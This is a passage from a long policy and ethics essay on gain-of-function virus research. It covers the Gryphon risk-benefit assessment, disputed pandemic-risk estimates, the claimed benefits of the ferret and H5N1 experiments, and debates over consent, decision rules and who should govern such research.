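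Casagrande (2016) described the method to the NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. To estimate infections, his team drew fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of mistakes and equipment failures let a pathogen out. Laboratory staff supplied details such as how often they ran each kind of experiment. The team used a second model to estimate whether public health measures would stop an outbreak after the first few cases, and a third to estimate the toll of a global outbreak. They ran the calculations many times with different plausible inputs to see how much the results varied.

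Gryphon mostly compared the risk from an altered virus with the risk from the natural virus it came from. In Casagrande's example, researchers change a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's existing immunity no longer recognises it. This makes an outbreak two to three times more likely to escape local control, and a resulting pandemic could kill ten times as many people. Multiplying the two gives a 20- to 30-fold increase in risk.

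Most laboratory accidents, even with the most contagious flu viruses, would not start a local outbreak, and most local outbreaks would not become pandemics. Making a virus more transmissible raised the risk most clearly for bird flu and coronaviruses, whose natural forms did not spread well enough among people to cause a pandemic. Stricter containment could offset some of the risk, as work with pandemic flu strains at biosafety level 3 carried about a tenth of the infection risk of work with seasonal flu at biosafety level 2.

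Gryphon also looked at deliberate harm, for which it had less data. Someone who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than a laboratory worker with an accidental infection, because laboratories monitor and isolate their staff. Casagrande calculated that one such act every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as all the accidents. Fouchier and his critics had calculated only the risk of accidents, but Casagrande concluded that biosecurity deserved as much attention as biosafety.

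NIH had asked for an absolute estimate of the accident risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande explained that the data were too poor to produce one. Human error dominated the results. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. Yet the team found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, on animal bites, and had to borrow error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Comparing the risks of natural and altered viruses avoided much of this problem. If a worker is equally likely to spill either virus, the unknown spill rate cancels out.

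A comparison of relative risk is not enough to decide whether to fund an experiment. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low starting point should rule out a project when colleagues down the hall might be working on a more dangerous natural virus. He thought relative figures could help officials decide whether a laboratory needed extra precautions, but not whether an experiment's benefits justified its risk.

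How dangerous an altered virus appeared also depended on which natural virus it was compared with. In January 2016 Gryphon treated the 1918 pandemic strain as the most dangerous natural flu virus. By February it ranked the 1957 strain highest instead, because the 2009 pandemic had left many people partly immune to the 1918 virus.

Outside experts had little time to check any of this before the board's January meeting. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, covered only the accident chapter because he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages.

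In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) later took the report to imply an absolute probability of 0.002 to 0.1% per year that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a global pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four on the assumption that only a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, which gave a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8% per year. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years (about 3% per year), so on these figures a natural pandemic is between 4 and 200 times more likely than one caused by research. The range is wide and the two multipliers are rough, but even the lowest US figure is several hundred thousand times Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory.

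### Deciding with such different estimates

Expected deaths are an average, which can mislead when disasters are rare. A 0.01% annual chance of 17 million deaths comes to 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year, but a laboratory with that risk would kill nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and 17 million people in the remaining one. A factory that killed 1,700 people every year would have the same average, but regulators would notice the deaths and step in. A rare catastrophe may come without warning, because several decades without an accident are likely whether the annual risk is one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

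People may reasonably give more weight to avoiding the catastrophe than the average suggests. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, his 2016 ethical analysis for NIH, Selgelid argued that policy should reflect the public's values and attitudes to risk as far as possible. He also thought that, other things being equal, a study is harder to justify if its risks would be hard to manage.

An official can give weight to both estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited earlier work on very small probabilities of disaster, which recommends allowing for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose the official is 99.9% confident in Fouchier's figure and gives the remaining 0.1% to the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The combined chance of a pandemic is then about 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in 10 million per laboratory-year. That is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure and means about 1.7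 expected deaths per laboratory-year. If the official is only 90% confident in Fouchier's figure, expected deaths rise to about 170. In both cases the result depends almost entirely on how much the official trusts Fouchier's calculation.

This reasoning is open to abuse, because a frightening enough scenario can dominate the result even with very little weight. The alternative estimate therefore needs its own evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their infection rate on real accidents, but their upper limit on deaths depends on a much more speculative assumption about how lethal an altered virus would be.

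Officials can also make disputed assumptions conditions for doing the research. Fouchier himself said it should resume only in laboratories with safeguards comparable to his own. A funder could require vaccination, quarantine and independent inspection, and then check whether they work. Regular blood tests would be especially useful because they could reveal unnoticed infections, and much of the gap between the two estimates depends on how often these occur.

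Casagrande wanted officials to set the highest acceptable risk for each level of containment in advance, whatever the pathogen or experiment. Researchers and critics could then argue about whether a project met that limit, instead of each using their own. Applying the limit would still require good absolute estimates of risk, which will change as data improve. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (Fears and ter Meulen, 2015) reported that a working group of European science academies had, for similar reasons, rejected the idea of a "once and for all" calculation of benefits and risks.

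## What benefits were claimed and how they were tested

The risk estimates covered only half of the decision. An official also needs to know what the experiments would achieve, and their defenders said the results would save lives in four ways:

- Health authorities would recognise dangerous changes in animal viruses before a pandemic began.
- Governments would choose better strains for the vaccines they prepare in advance.
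- Companies would develop drugs and vaccines sooner.
- Scientists would understand how a virus becomes able to spread among people.

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Lipsitch said his opponents argue that if scientists can do something in the laboratory, they will understand what nature will do. But a laboratory result can save lives only if someone uses it, and there is much less evidence that people have used such results than that the research produced them.

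### The benefit half of the Gryphon assessment

Gryphon Scientific, the firm that modelled the accident risks for NIH, also assessed the benefits. Casagrande told the NSABB that his team had collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who made them and tried to confirm or refute each one. The team also interviewed researchers and specialists in surveillance, preparedness, and drug and vaccine development. It then compared the benefits of the research with those of other methods. The table summarises the team's main conclusions.

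| Research | Intended benefit | Gryphon's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Making flu viruses grow better for vaccine production | More effective seasonal vaccines and faster pandemic vaccines | The only way to improve production in the near term |
| Studying how flu viruses escape drugs still in development | New drugs | Uniquely critical for development and approval |
| Adapting coronaviruses to laboratory animals | Animals in which to study the disease and test treatments | Critical |
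| Studying how flu viruses evade existing immunity | Better seasonal vaccines | A potential benefit |
| Studying how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Basic knowledge | Some unique benefits, but other approaches are available |
| Making animal flu viruses more infectious, transmissible or virulent | Pandemic risk assessment and choice of vaccine strains | Other data contribute more, but the results help when a virus first emerges |

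The clearest benefits came from work that few people wanted to stop. The ferret experiments belong in the last row, where Gryphon found the research useful but secondary. They made bird flu more transmissible, which was the change that made it a pandemic risk in Gryphon's models. The case that research was indispensable was therefore one of the weaker ones for the most dangerous work on that virus.

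Casagrande gave these conclusions in words, with no estimate of lives saved to compare with the expected deaths. The team also relied partly on interviews with people who did the research, who knew it best but had reason to judge it favorably.

### Watching for dangerous animal viruses

A proposal by Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, illustrates the surveillance claim. Between 2013 and 2017, the bird flu virus H7N9 infected nearly 1,600 people, mostly in China, and killed about 600. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, Sutton found that the virus sometimes spread between ferrets in adjacent cages and picked up new mutations as it did. In 2018 he proposed testing whether those mutations helped it spread. If they did, finding them in other H7N9 viruses would signal a higher pandemic risk.

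Such a warning can save lives only if the mutations have the same effect in wild strains as in the laboratory and someone finds a virus that carries them before it spreads widely. Officials must also respond in a way they otherwise would not have, and the response must work.

There is evidence against relying on the first step. Lipsitch and Galvani reported that when scientists put mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses did not bind to human cells as the original ones had. A mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of dangerous mutations can cause false alarms and miss real threats. Gryphon recognised the problem too. *New USG DURC policy*, published by Biosafety Now, a group that opposes the research, quotes Gryphon's full assessment as saying that several uncertainties "significantly compromise the predictive value of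 molecular markers".

Sutton answered that the particular mutations matter less than what they do to the virus. Kawaoka and Fouchier found different mutations with comparable effects, and researchers now look for similar changes whenever a new H5N1 virus appears. That makes the claim more plausible, but the laboratory evidence still comes from ferrets. Casagrande told the board that nobody could use an increase in spread between ferrets to calculate how much more the virus would spread through a city.

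Finding the virus in time was also difficult. Between 2008 and 2013, governments reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, affecting over 5 million birds. Lipsitch and Galvani noted that one of the two main public databases received only about 1,400 genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds over the same period, and that most were over eight months old when they became available. Faster sequencing and wider sampling would help whether or not anyone repeated the ferret experiments.

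H7N9 provides evidence about how officials respond to warnings. By 2014 scientists knew that natural strains from patients could spread through the air between ferrets, and that the virus had probably passed between people several times. This was a stronger warning than a match with an engineered virus, yet most live bird markets in China remained open. China vaccinated its chickens in 2017, after the virus had been infecting people for four years, and human infections then died away.

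### The test in American dairy cattle

In 2024 H5N1, the virus studied in the ferret experiments, spread among American dairy cattle for the first time, in animals that people handle every day. Researchers had known the results of those experiments for twelve years. By the end of 2024 the virus had infected more than 60 people in the United States, most of them dairy and poultry workers. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, put the number of confirmed human cases from dairy herds at 41 by December 2025.

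Sutton's account is the best evidence that the experiments mattered. He told Undark that H5N1 viruses with the relevant mutations "are prioritized for vaccine development and risk assessment". An NIH spokesperson said that earlier research had shown which mutations were a greater threat to humans. If both are right, the experiments affected how scientists ranked the viruses they found.

But a higher ranking saves lives only if it changes what someone does. Neither GAO nor Undark names a decision about the herds, their workers or the vaccine supply that officials made because of the ferret results. Neither set out to trace individual government decisions, so they may have missed one. The Department of Agriculture ordered testing of the nation's milk in December 2024, but it already knew that the virus was in dairy herds, which was reason enough to test. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan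 virologist who has defended gain-of-function research, suggested stockpiling H5N1 vaccine as a precaution, which would also make sense without the experiments.

A proper test would start with the government's risk assessments of the cattle virus. Independent reviewers could remove the ferret results and see whether the virus's ranking changed. If it did, they could check whether the new ranking would have changed a vaccine order or a protective measure. Without such a test, the dairy outbreak shows that scientists had a use for the findings, but not that the findings protected anyone.

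### Vaccines and drugs

A vaccine made in advance works best if it resembles the virus that eventually arrives. Lipsitch and Galvani objected that the experiments explore only a few of the ways a bird flu virus might adapt, so nobody can know whether a laboratory strain resembles the next pandemic virus. They thought it might be better to stockpile universal vaccines, which are designed to work against many flu strains. In 2014 those vaccines were still in development, so their benefit was uncertain too.

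Experts also disagree about whether gain-of-function research speeds up the development of drugs and vaccines. According to Lipsitch and Galvani, vaccine developers have disputed this claim because they have made many vaccines without knowing in molecular detail how the pathogen spreads. GAO reviewed publications from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts. Four said the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19, and four disagreed. One supporter said scientists had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells so they could test whether a vaccine worked. One opponent said companies develop drugs and vaccines against threats found in nature, and a dangerous mutation found in a laboratory may never occur in nature.

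This dispute is partly about what counts as a contribution. Some of the publications GAO reviewed credit the research with adding to knowledge that others later use. Others count only direct use, and one from 2023 argues that earlier experiments on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not directly led to any approved drug or vaccine. Direct use is a harsh standard for basic science, but a general contribution to knowledge is too easy to claim. A fairer test is whether a particular product would have arrived later, or not at all, without the experiment. GAO's sources provide little evidence on this, because most of the journal publications were commentaries.

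Defenders can point to how widely scientists use these methods. Schuerger and colleagues found the 7,000 papers using machine learning and expert review, and linked about 24% of them to vaccine development. That is a good reason not to restrict the methods as a whole.

The study's total doesn't settle the value of the disputed experiments, because it combines gain-of-function research with loss-of-function research, which appeared in more of the papers. The study's example of a vaccine, against chickenpox, came from weakening a virus. The search also covered any change in a pathogen's growth or drug resistance, and a paper can relate to vaccine development without leading to a vaccine. Experiments that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen are very rare by comparison, so a quarter of this large field could be useful for vaccines even if those experiments contributed nothing.

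A 2023 commentary in the *Journal of Virology* has the same problem. In it, more than 100 scientists listed useful gain-of-function experiments, and the list puts the H5N1 work alongside cancer treatments, microbes that clean up hazardous waste, and research on hardier crops, which few critics wanted to stop.

### Knowledge of how viruses spread

The claim that this research advances basic knowledge has the best support. Virologists had disagreed about whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals without losing the fitness it needs to survive, and the ferret experiments addressed that question. Seven of GAO's eight experts said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven called the advances only incremental.

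Work on bat coronaviruses also produced a warning that some of these viruses could infect human cells. GAO describes two studies that helped show this. In 2013 researchers isolated a natural virus from a horseshoe bat and found that it could infect human cells. In 2015 Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina reported an experiment with an engineered virus. GAO classed the experiment as gain-of-function research of concern, and Baric is among the field's leading defenders. The engineered virus may have strengthened the warning, but part of it had already come from the natural virus.

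Such a warning can save lives only if governments believe it, spend money on preparation and prepare for roughly the right virus. Like the NSABB's dissenters in 2012, Lipsitch doubted that H5N1 would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory. He also told Undark that the research had provided no new information useful for countermeasures against H5N1 in people. One report that GAO reviewed noted that the benefits may take time to appear. That is often true of basic research, but it also means that a lack of benefits by any given date doesn't show that the claim was wrong.

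### Could safer research provide the same benefit?

Even a real benefit may not justify a dangerous experiment if safer research could provide it. Lipsitch and Galvani based this test on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment produce results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study" and that its risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem it addresses. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that these principles apply even more strongly when an experiment endangers the wider public.

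HHS had already adopted a narrower test for H5N1 and H7N9, under which it would fund experiments to make these viruses more transmissible only if no safer method could answer the same scientific question. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to ask whether safer work could provide the same public health benefit. In many cases, the choice of test determines whether an experiment is justified. There may be no substitute for the experiment if the question is whether a certain H5N1 strain can become airborne between mammals, but if the aim is to reduce deaths in the next pandemic, the alternatives include faster vaccine production and better surveillance.

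Lipsitch and Galvani listed many alternatives. Scientists can model viral proteins on a computer, test single proteins, or use viruses that cannot reproduce. They can also compare natural strains from birds with strains from patients, or do animal experiments with seasonal flu, to which people already have some immunity. Many of these methods cost less and let researchers examine far more variants, which helps when a mutation's effect varies between strains.

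The philosopher Nicholas Evans has argued that different experiments can serve the same values. A funder that values protection against pandemics can therefore choose between projects that answer different questions. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, made a similar point about the ferret experiments. He thought the researchers could have used a harmless strain to show that bird flu can adapt to spread among mammals. That would have been safer but might not have shown whether H5N1 could become transmissible and remain deadly, which was what worried governments.

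Virologists reply that some questions can be answered only by studying the whole live virus. Casadevall, by then at Johns Hopkins, said in Undark's *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* (2025) that these experiments can provide clear information "not available from other sources". He would allow them only if humanity critically needed the information and the work was safe. Lipsitch and Galvani agreed in part, accepting that a full understanding of spread would eventually require studies of intact viruses because spread depends on many parts of a virus working together.

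But researchers who need an intact virus don't always have to create a new and more dangerous one. They can study natural viruses, or trace how today's seasonal strains came to spread among people. These methods can't answer questions about changes that have not yet happened in nature. The funder must then decide how valuable the answer would be, and the lack of another method doesn't make it more valuable. Lipsitch himself accepted gain-of-function work with highly pathogenic strains in narrow circumstances, for example to learn how a virus already infecting millions of people escapes immunity. In that case the benefit is more immediate and the original virus is already widespread.

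### The defence of the research in 2026

The July 2026 ban on federal funding revived the argument. On 16 August Ian Lipkin, a Columbia virologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies risk and decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, published a commentary in the *Baltimore Sun* arguing that the country needed gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson quoted much of it in a hostile reply.

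Lipkin and Fischhoff wrote that American scientists who propose such work "bear a heavy burden of proof". These scientists must show that success would bring great benefits and provide rigorous plans for preventing and containing accidents, which other scientists and safety experts review. They also have a personal reason to be careful, because they work in the laboratory themselves. Lipkin and Fischhoff pointed to recent outbreaks of mpox, Andes hantavirus and Bundibugyo, a relative of Ebola, and warned that the policy would stop the science needed against such threats. They argued that once laboratories close, staff disperse and expertise disappears.

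Wain-Hobson accused them of confusing gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous part. He asked for one example in which the dangerous part had helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. In his view, the help in the Andes outbreak came from earlier study of the natural virus, which let scientists tell the public that it passes between people only with difficulty. He also asked why NIAID had approved the H5N1 work if review was so rigorous.

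His request for an example is fair, and the outbreaks Lipkin and Fischhoff cited mostly support studying natural viruses. But his claim that the research has no public benefit goes further than the findings of Gryphon, which saw a limited role for it in assessing new flu viruses. He also dismissed the loss of expertise as irrelevant. That loss would matter if an outbreak response needed the same laboratories and staff, although a government could keep them working on safer projects.

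Other scientists also worried about losing useful work. In 2023, Imperiale warned in Michigan Medicine's *Virologists call for rational discourse on gain of function research* against overly restricting scientists' ability to generate protective knowledge. Martonicz (2026) reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious disease experts repeated the concern after the 2026 policy. The concern counts more heavily against the policy the further officials apply it beyond the few disputed experiments.

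### Uncertain benefits, uncertain catastrophe and the burden of proof

A rough calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. If ten laboratories each had a 0.01% annual chance of causing a pandemic, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, together they would add about 0.1% a year to the roughly 3% annual chance of a natural flu pandemic. If both kinds of pandemic were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent about one thirtieth of the deaths from natural pandemics to offset the deaths it would be expected to cause. At the high end of the estimate, it would have to prevent a third. Under Fouchier's much lower estimate, almost any benefit would be enough.

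If surveillance is the only benefit, suppose each of its first three steps has even odds: the mutation behaves the same way in nature, someone finds it in time, and officials act on it. Only one case in eight then leads to action, which would have to prevent about a quarter of the deaths in those cases to prevent a thirtieth of all the deaths. These odds are invented, and other assumptions would change the answer. Knowledge can stay useful long after the experiments end, which lowers the threshold. But an altered virus might be deadlier than a natural one, and published methods remain available for misuse, both of which raise it.

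GAO's sources disagreed about whether the research had produced medical benefits, and none identified an outbreak that it had definitively caused. One of the eight experts considered COVID-19 such a case "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the origin of that pandemic remains disputed. With so little evidence, much depends on whether supporters or critics of the research bear the burden of proof.

The ferret experiments were over before the public debate began, so the burden of proof at first fell on the critics. On 30 December 2011, before either paper appeared, Fauci, Collins and their colleague Gary Nabel defended the work in the *Washington Post* as "A flu risk worth taking". In 2012 Fauci wrote that its supporters had a responsibility to address concerns thoughtfully and respectfully, even if that delayed important experiments. Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, objected that nobody had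 analysed the risks and benefits beforehand. NIH commissioned such an analysis, the Gryphon study, only in 2015.

The 2014 pause put the burden on researchers, who now needed an exemption to continue. By 2026 even Wain-Hobson agreed with Lipkin and Fischhoff that scientists proposing dangerous experiments should have to demonstrate great benefits, but he did not believe reviewers had ever required this. Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted an impartial assessment as part of an international discussion that was not dominated by people with an interest in performing or funding the research. The Gryphon study did not meet that standard because NIH controlled it.

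## Who may impose a pandemic risk without consent

An experiment whose expected benefits exceeded its expected deaths could still save some people and kill others, none of whom would have agreed to the exchange. That objection would remain even if scientists agreed on all the estimates of risk and benefit.

### The argument from consent

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers need the consent of anyone their experiment puts at risk.
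2. An experiment that could start a pandemic puts everyone at risk.
3. Nobody can obtain everyone's consent.
4. So the experiment needs some justification other than consent, or it must stop.

The rule about consent comes from the ethics of research on human subjects. The Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of principles for such research, requires researchers to let their subjects choose "what shall or shall not happen to them". The Nuremberg Code likewise begins with voluntary consent. But the rule doesn't straightforwardly cover bystanders to a virus experiment, who aren't research subjects because nobody recruits them, treats them or collects data on them.

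Lipsitch and Galvani based their case on the Nuremberg Code's conditions about benefits and safer alternatives, rather than on its consent requirement, and on a statement by 74 national science academies that scientists "have an obligation to do no harm". Leaving out consent probably made their argument stronger, since a strict consent rule could also forbid the work on natural flu strains that they supported. But the Code requires consent in addition to those other conditions. A drug trial with excellent prospects still can't enrol unwilling patients, so under Lipsitch and Galvani's argument a bystander would have less protection than a trial volunteer. According to The New Atlantis, defenders of the research resented the implied comparison with Nazi science.

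Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research*, observed that research ethics had focused on human subjects, while accidental infections fell under occupational health. Neither tradition dealt with accidents that could endanger the public. Ten years later, The New Atlantis still found no agreed ethical guidelines for experiments that threaten whole populations.

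Everyone is at risk, but the risk to each person may be small. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, a year of this research in one laboratory exposes the average person to a chance of death between one in 3.5 million and one in 5,000. Most people would ignore the lower risk. The higher one is roughly the average yearly risk of dying on the world's roads, and few people would want a stranger to add another risk of that size without asking them.

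Universal consent to a pandemic risk is impossible, because billions of people, many of them children, would have to understand the experiment, and a single refusal would stop it. But a funder that refuses every proposal could also expose people to danger without their consent, if the research would have helped control a natural pandemic. The two cases are not quite equal, because most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one.

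The most serious reply to the argument is that ordinary life would be impossible without imposing risks on people without their consent. Anyone who drives down a street endangers the residents without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Selgelid discusses, concluded that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of "an equitable system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

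Driving nearly meets this test. Most people travel by road or buy goods carried by road, and drivers impose similar risks on one another. A few dozen laboratories doing flu experiments would endanger billions of people who impose no comparable risk in return. A defender could answer that the relevant system is science as a whole, which has given nearly everyone vaccines and better crops. Selgelid thought even science might fail a strict version of Hansson's test, because rich countries gain more from it than poor ones. He preferred a softer version, in which a fairer system makes a risk more acceptable. But an official deciding on one experiment has good reason to judge it separately, since refusing it would leave the rest of science in place.

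Good intentions don't remove the problem either. Selgelid considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an action with a harmful side effect that the agent foresees but does not intend. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke applied it to dual use research and concluded that scientists and funders share moral responsibility for harms they foresee and make possible, even when someone else causes them. She argued that they must at least reduce the risk.

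### Substitutes for individual consent

Selgelid proposed eight criteria for deciding which experiments to fund. Together they cover most of the substitutes for consent that other writers have suggested.

| Criterion | What makes a study more acceptable |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | It addresses an important public health question |
| Proportionality | Reviewers can reasonably expect it to answer the question and to bring benefits greater than the risks |
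| Minimisation of risks | No safer research would bring equal benefits, and the researchers take reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | Health authorities could control the consequences of an accident or misuse |
| Justice | Risks and benefits fall fairly, and anyone harmed receives compensation |
| Good governance | The decision reflects the public's values and its attitude to risk |
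| Evidence | Reviewers have good information on all these matters, including what the public wants |
| International outlook | Other countries accept the research and have had a part in the decision |

He meant these as matters of degree. A study could do badly on one criterion and make up for it on another, and he offered no formula for combining the results. He argued that strict conditions need thresholds, and that nobody can define exactly when a risk becomes "manageable". This is reasonable, but if a large enough promised benefit can make up for a lack of fairness or public support, people's right not to be exposed protects them less as researchers promise more.

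The most widely supported substitute for consent is a favourable balance of benefit and risk. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) recognised a duty to choose less risky research when it would be equally beneficial, as the Pathogens Project noted in a 2024 report published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A favourable balance shows that an experiment is worth doing overall, but it does not give the people at risk any say or ensure that they are the ones who benefit.

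The bioethicist Alta Charo warned that the benefits of the research would go disproportionately to wealthy people and countries, which have better access to health care. A warning about a new flu strain, for example, is much more useful to a country that can buy vaccine. Strict safety rules can also be unfair, as Lipkin pointed out in 2012, because requiring the highest containment level could exclude scientists in poorer countries from the research.

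Compensation has a precedent in quarantine. Some public health ethicists hold that a government that confines people to protect others owes them something in return, and Selgelid thought that imposing a risk might infringe liberty in a similar way. Compensation could work for a small outbreak. After a pandemic, even $10,000 for each of the 17 million deaths in the mildest case considered earlier would cost $170 billion, several times NIH's annual budget. Claimants would also have to show which laboratory was responsible, and judging by the continuing dispute over the origin of COVID-19, that could be hard.

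If individuals cannot consent, perhaps communities can consent through institutions that answer to them. Selgelid favoured deliberative democracy, in which members of the public hear evidence and debate a question before giving their views. He also pointed to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had reviewed difficult gene therapy trials in public, and suggested that the NSABB could play a similar role. However, he doubted whether reviewers should discuss the details of dangerous virus experiments in public, since this could spread the information they wanted to contain.

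Democratic approval in one country would also leave out most of the people at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Galvani therefore called for international agreement on acceptable risks. Selgelid asked only for consultation and negotiation as far as feasible, with acceptance abroad counting in a study's favour. His proposal is easier to carry out, but it leaves the funding country free to go ahead over other countries' objections.

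### Choosing when the odds are uncertain

Even a perfectly representative body would need a way to choose between a likely benefit and an unlikely catastrophe. Selgelid compared several decision rules using a hypothetical H5N1 example.

Without the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected toll is 10 million deaths. With the research, the natural pandemic is just as likely, but half the time new control measures reduce its toll to 40 million. There is also a 1.1% chance that an accident or deliberate misuse causes a pandemic. In most of those cases the virus is no worse than a natural one, but in a few it kills between 1 billion and 2.5 billion people. The expected toll with the research is 9.66 million deaths.

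An official who wants to minimise expected deaths would fund the research, because in the example it prevents 3 million expected deaths from natural pandemics and causes 2.66 million, a net saving of 340,000. But the decision would reverse if the chance of the research causing a pandemic were 1.25% instead of 1.1%, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An official who followed it would refuse the research, because the worst outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with it and 100 million without it. Selgelid defended some caution of this kind with the example of a bet on a die roll, which wins $20,001 on five of the six numbers and loses $100,000 on the sixth. The average gain is 83 cents, yet almost anyone without a fortune would be foolish to take the bet. But maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome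 is and how much good the official gives up to avoid it. It would forbid a study that was almost certain to save millions if the worst case with the study were even slightly worse than the worst case without it.

The opposite rule, maximax, is to choose the option with the best possible outcome. It doesn't favour either option in the H5N1 example, because the best outcome of both is no pandemic. But it could favour a study with only a tiny chance of leading to a vaccine against all flu strains.

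The precautionary principle has a similar problem. In its weak form, it means only that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, which few people dispute. Its strongest form forbids any action that might cause serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that this can forbid every option, since refusing to act might also cause serious harm. His own version applies only to catastrophes whose likelihood passes some threshold, which somebody must still choose. If both the research and its absence could lead to a catastrophe, even this version might rule out both.

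Selgelid concluded that each rule has some merit and that its weight should depend on the situation. Maximin deserves more weight when the stakes are high. Averages are a better guide when people can take the same gamble many times, because losses and gains then even out. People killed in a pandemic cannot take the gamble again, which seems a good reason for caution here. Reasonable people will still differ over how much caution is warranted, and Selgelid considered this the main argument for basing the decision on the public's attitudes.

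### The officials' defence of 2011

The most prominent early defence of the research came from the people who had paid for it. On 20 December 2011 the NSABB released its advice to withhold details of the two ferret studies (Garrett, 2011, *Laurie Garrett on Man-Made Deadly Flu*). Ten days later Fauci, Nabel (who ran the Vaccine Research Center at Fauci's institute) and Collins published this defence in the *Washington Post*.

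*A flu virus risk worth taking*, reprinted on the website Almendron, argued that identifying a dangerous virus "even a few months faster" would give health authorities critical time to respond. It also predicted that the findings would help with vaccines and new drugs. It acknowledged that the laboratory virus might not behave in people as it did in ferrets, and that a natural pandemic virus might arise in some other way. It said that the viruses were in high-security laboratories and that only people with a legitimate need would receive the sensitive details. The journals later published both papers in full, so access to those details was no longer restricted.

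The three officials disclosed that NIH had co-funded the studies, but disclosure only helps readers discount a biased judgement. The same agency had chosen the experiments and was now vouching for them. The officials' article also gave no estimate of the risk and did not discuss who should have the authority to accept it on behalf of everyone else.

Wain-Hobson (2026) claims that the article silenced virologists worldwide because few would contradict the people who controlled their grants. He says he has heard this first-hand but names nobody. "Silenced" is too strong, since Ebright, Lipsitch and six members of the NSABB all objected publicly within a few years. But scientists who depended on NIH for money did have a reason to keep quiet, and there is no way to know how many did.

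In a November 2012 article that Wain-Hobson quotes, Fauci wrote that scientists should explain the rationale for such experiments "well before they are performed" and discuss the risk to the public. This was an important concession, because no such discussion had preceded the ferret studies. But explaining a decision to the public in advance does not give the public a part in making it.

### Who took part in the decisions

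The NSABB was more independent than the officials, and its members held differing views. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was among the dissenters in 2012, while Imperiale, a prominent defender of the research, was also a member. A research ethicist served on the board in later years. But it was an American board advising the American government, and Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, where most of the known human cases of H5N1 had occurred, had no seats on it.

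WHO's technical meeting in February 2012 included 22 experts from around the world, but its membership was narrow. According to the meeting notice, reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines The Week in Review 13 February 2012* (2012), WHO invited people who were directly involved in the two studies, their review or their publication, or who knew about them. It left broader concerns to a later consultation "with wider input". The participants therefore discussed what to do with the results before anyone had asked a wider group whether such experiments should take place.

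The NSABB's public meetings from 2014 to 2016 were much more open, but the public could only comment, and few people outside the field could have followed a thousand-page risk assessment. The White House had made the decision to pause funding, and it was accountable to voters, but only to American ones.

Both sides accepted that participation had been too narrow. Selgelid found a clear consensus in the literature for wider public involvement and more openness, citing Fauci, Imperiale and Casadevall as well as the critics. In *Gain-of-function experiments* (2014), a published exchange with Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale and Lipsitch, Relman called it unethical to endanger so many members of the public and then consult only scientists, "or, even worse, just a small subset of scientists". He added that many conversations had involved only infectious disease researchers, whose conflicts of interest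 had received too little attention.

Honest researchers can have these conflicts too. A virologist who has spent years on a method tends to see its uses more clearly than its dangers, and may lose a laboratory if funding stops. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes this point about researchers whose livelihoods depend on the work, and notes that such decisions are usually left mainly to them.

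### The case for scientific self-government

The best argument for leaving these decisions to scientists is that outsiders often can't judge the facts. The board split in 2012 partly over how dangerous one altered virus was, which took expert knowledge to assess. The public can also misjudge risk. Sunstein argued that people notice some dangers far more readily than others, and they may give more weight to a frightening story about an escaped virus than to the deaths a new vaccine could prevent.

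Scientists have also restrained themselves before. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences published a letter calling for a pause in experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Researchers complied, although the technique had not harmed anyone. A conference at Asilomar in California then agreed on principles for resuming the work safely, and recombinant DNA is now used throughout biology. Admirers see Asilomar as a model of responsible science. Critics, according to The New Atlantis, say the scientists limited public participation and wrote their own guidelines to avoid government regulation.

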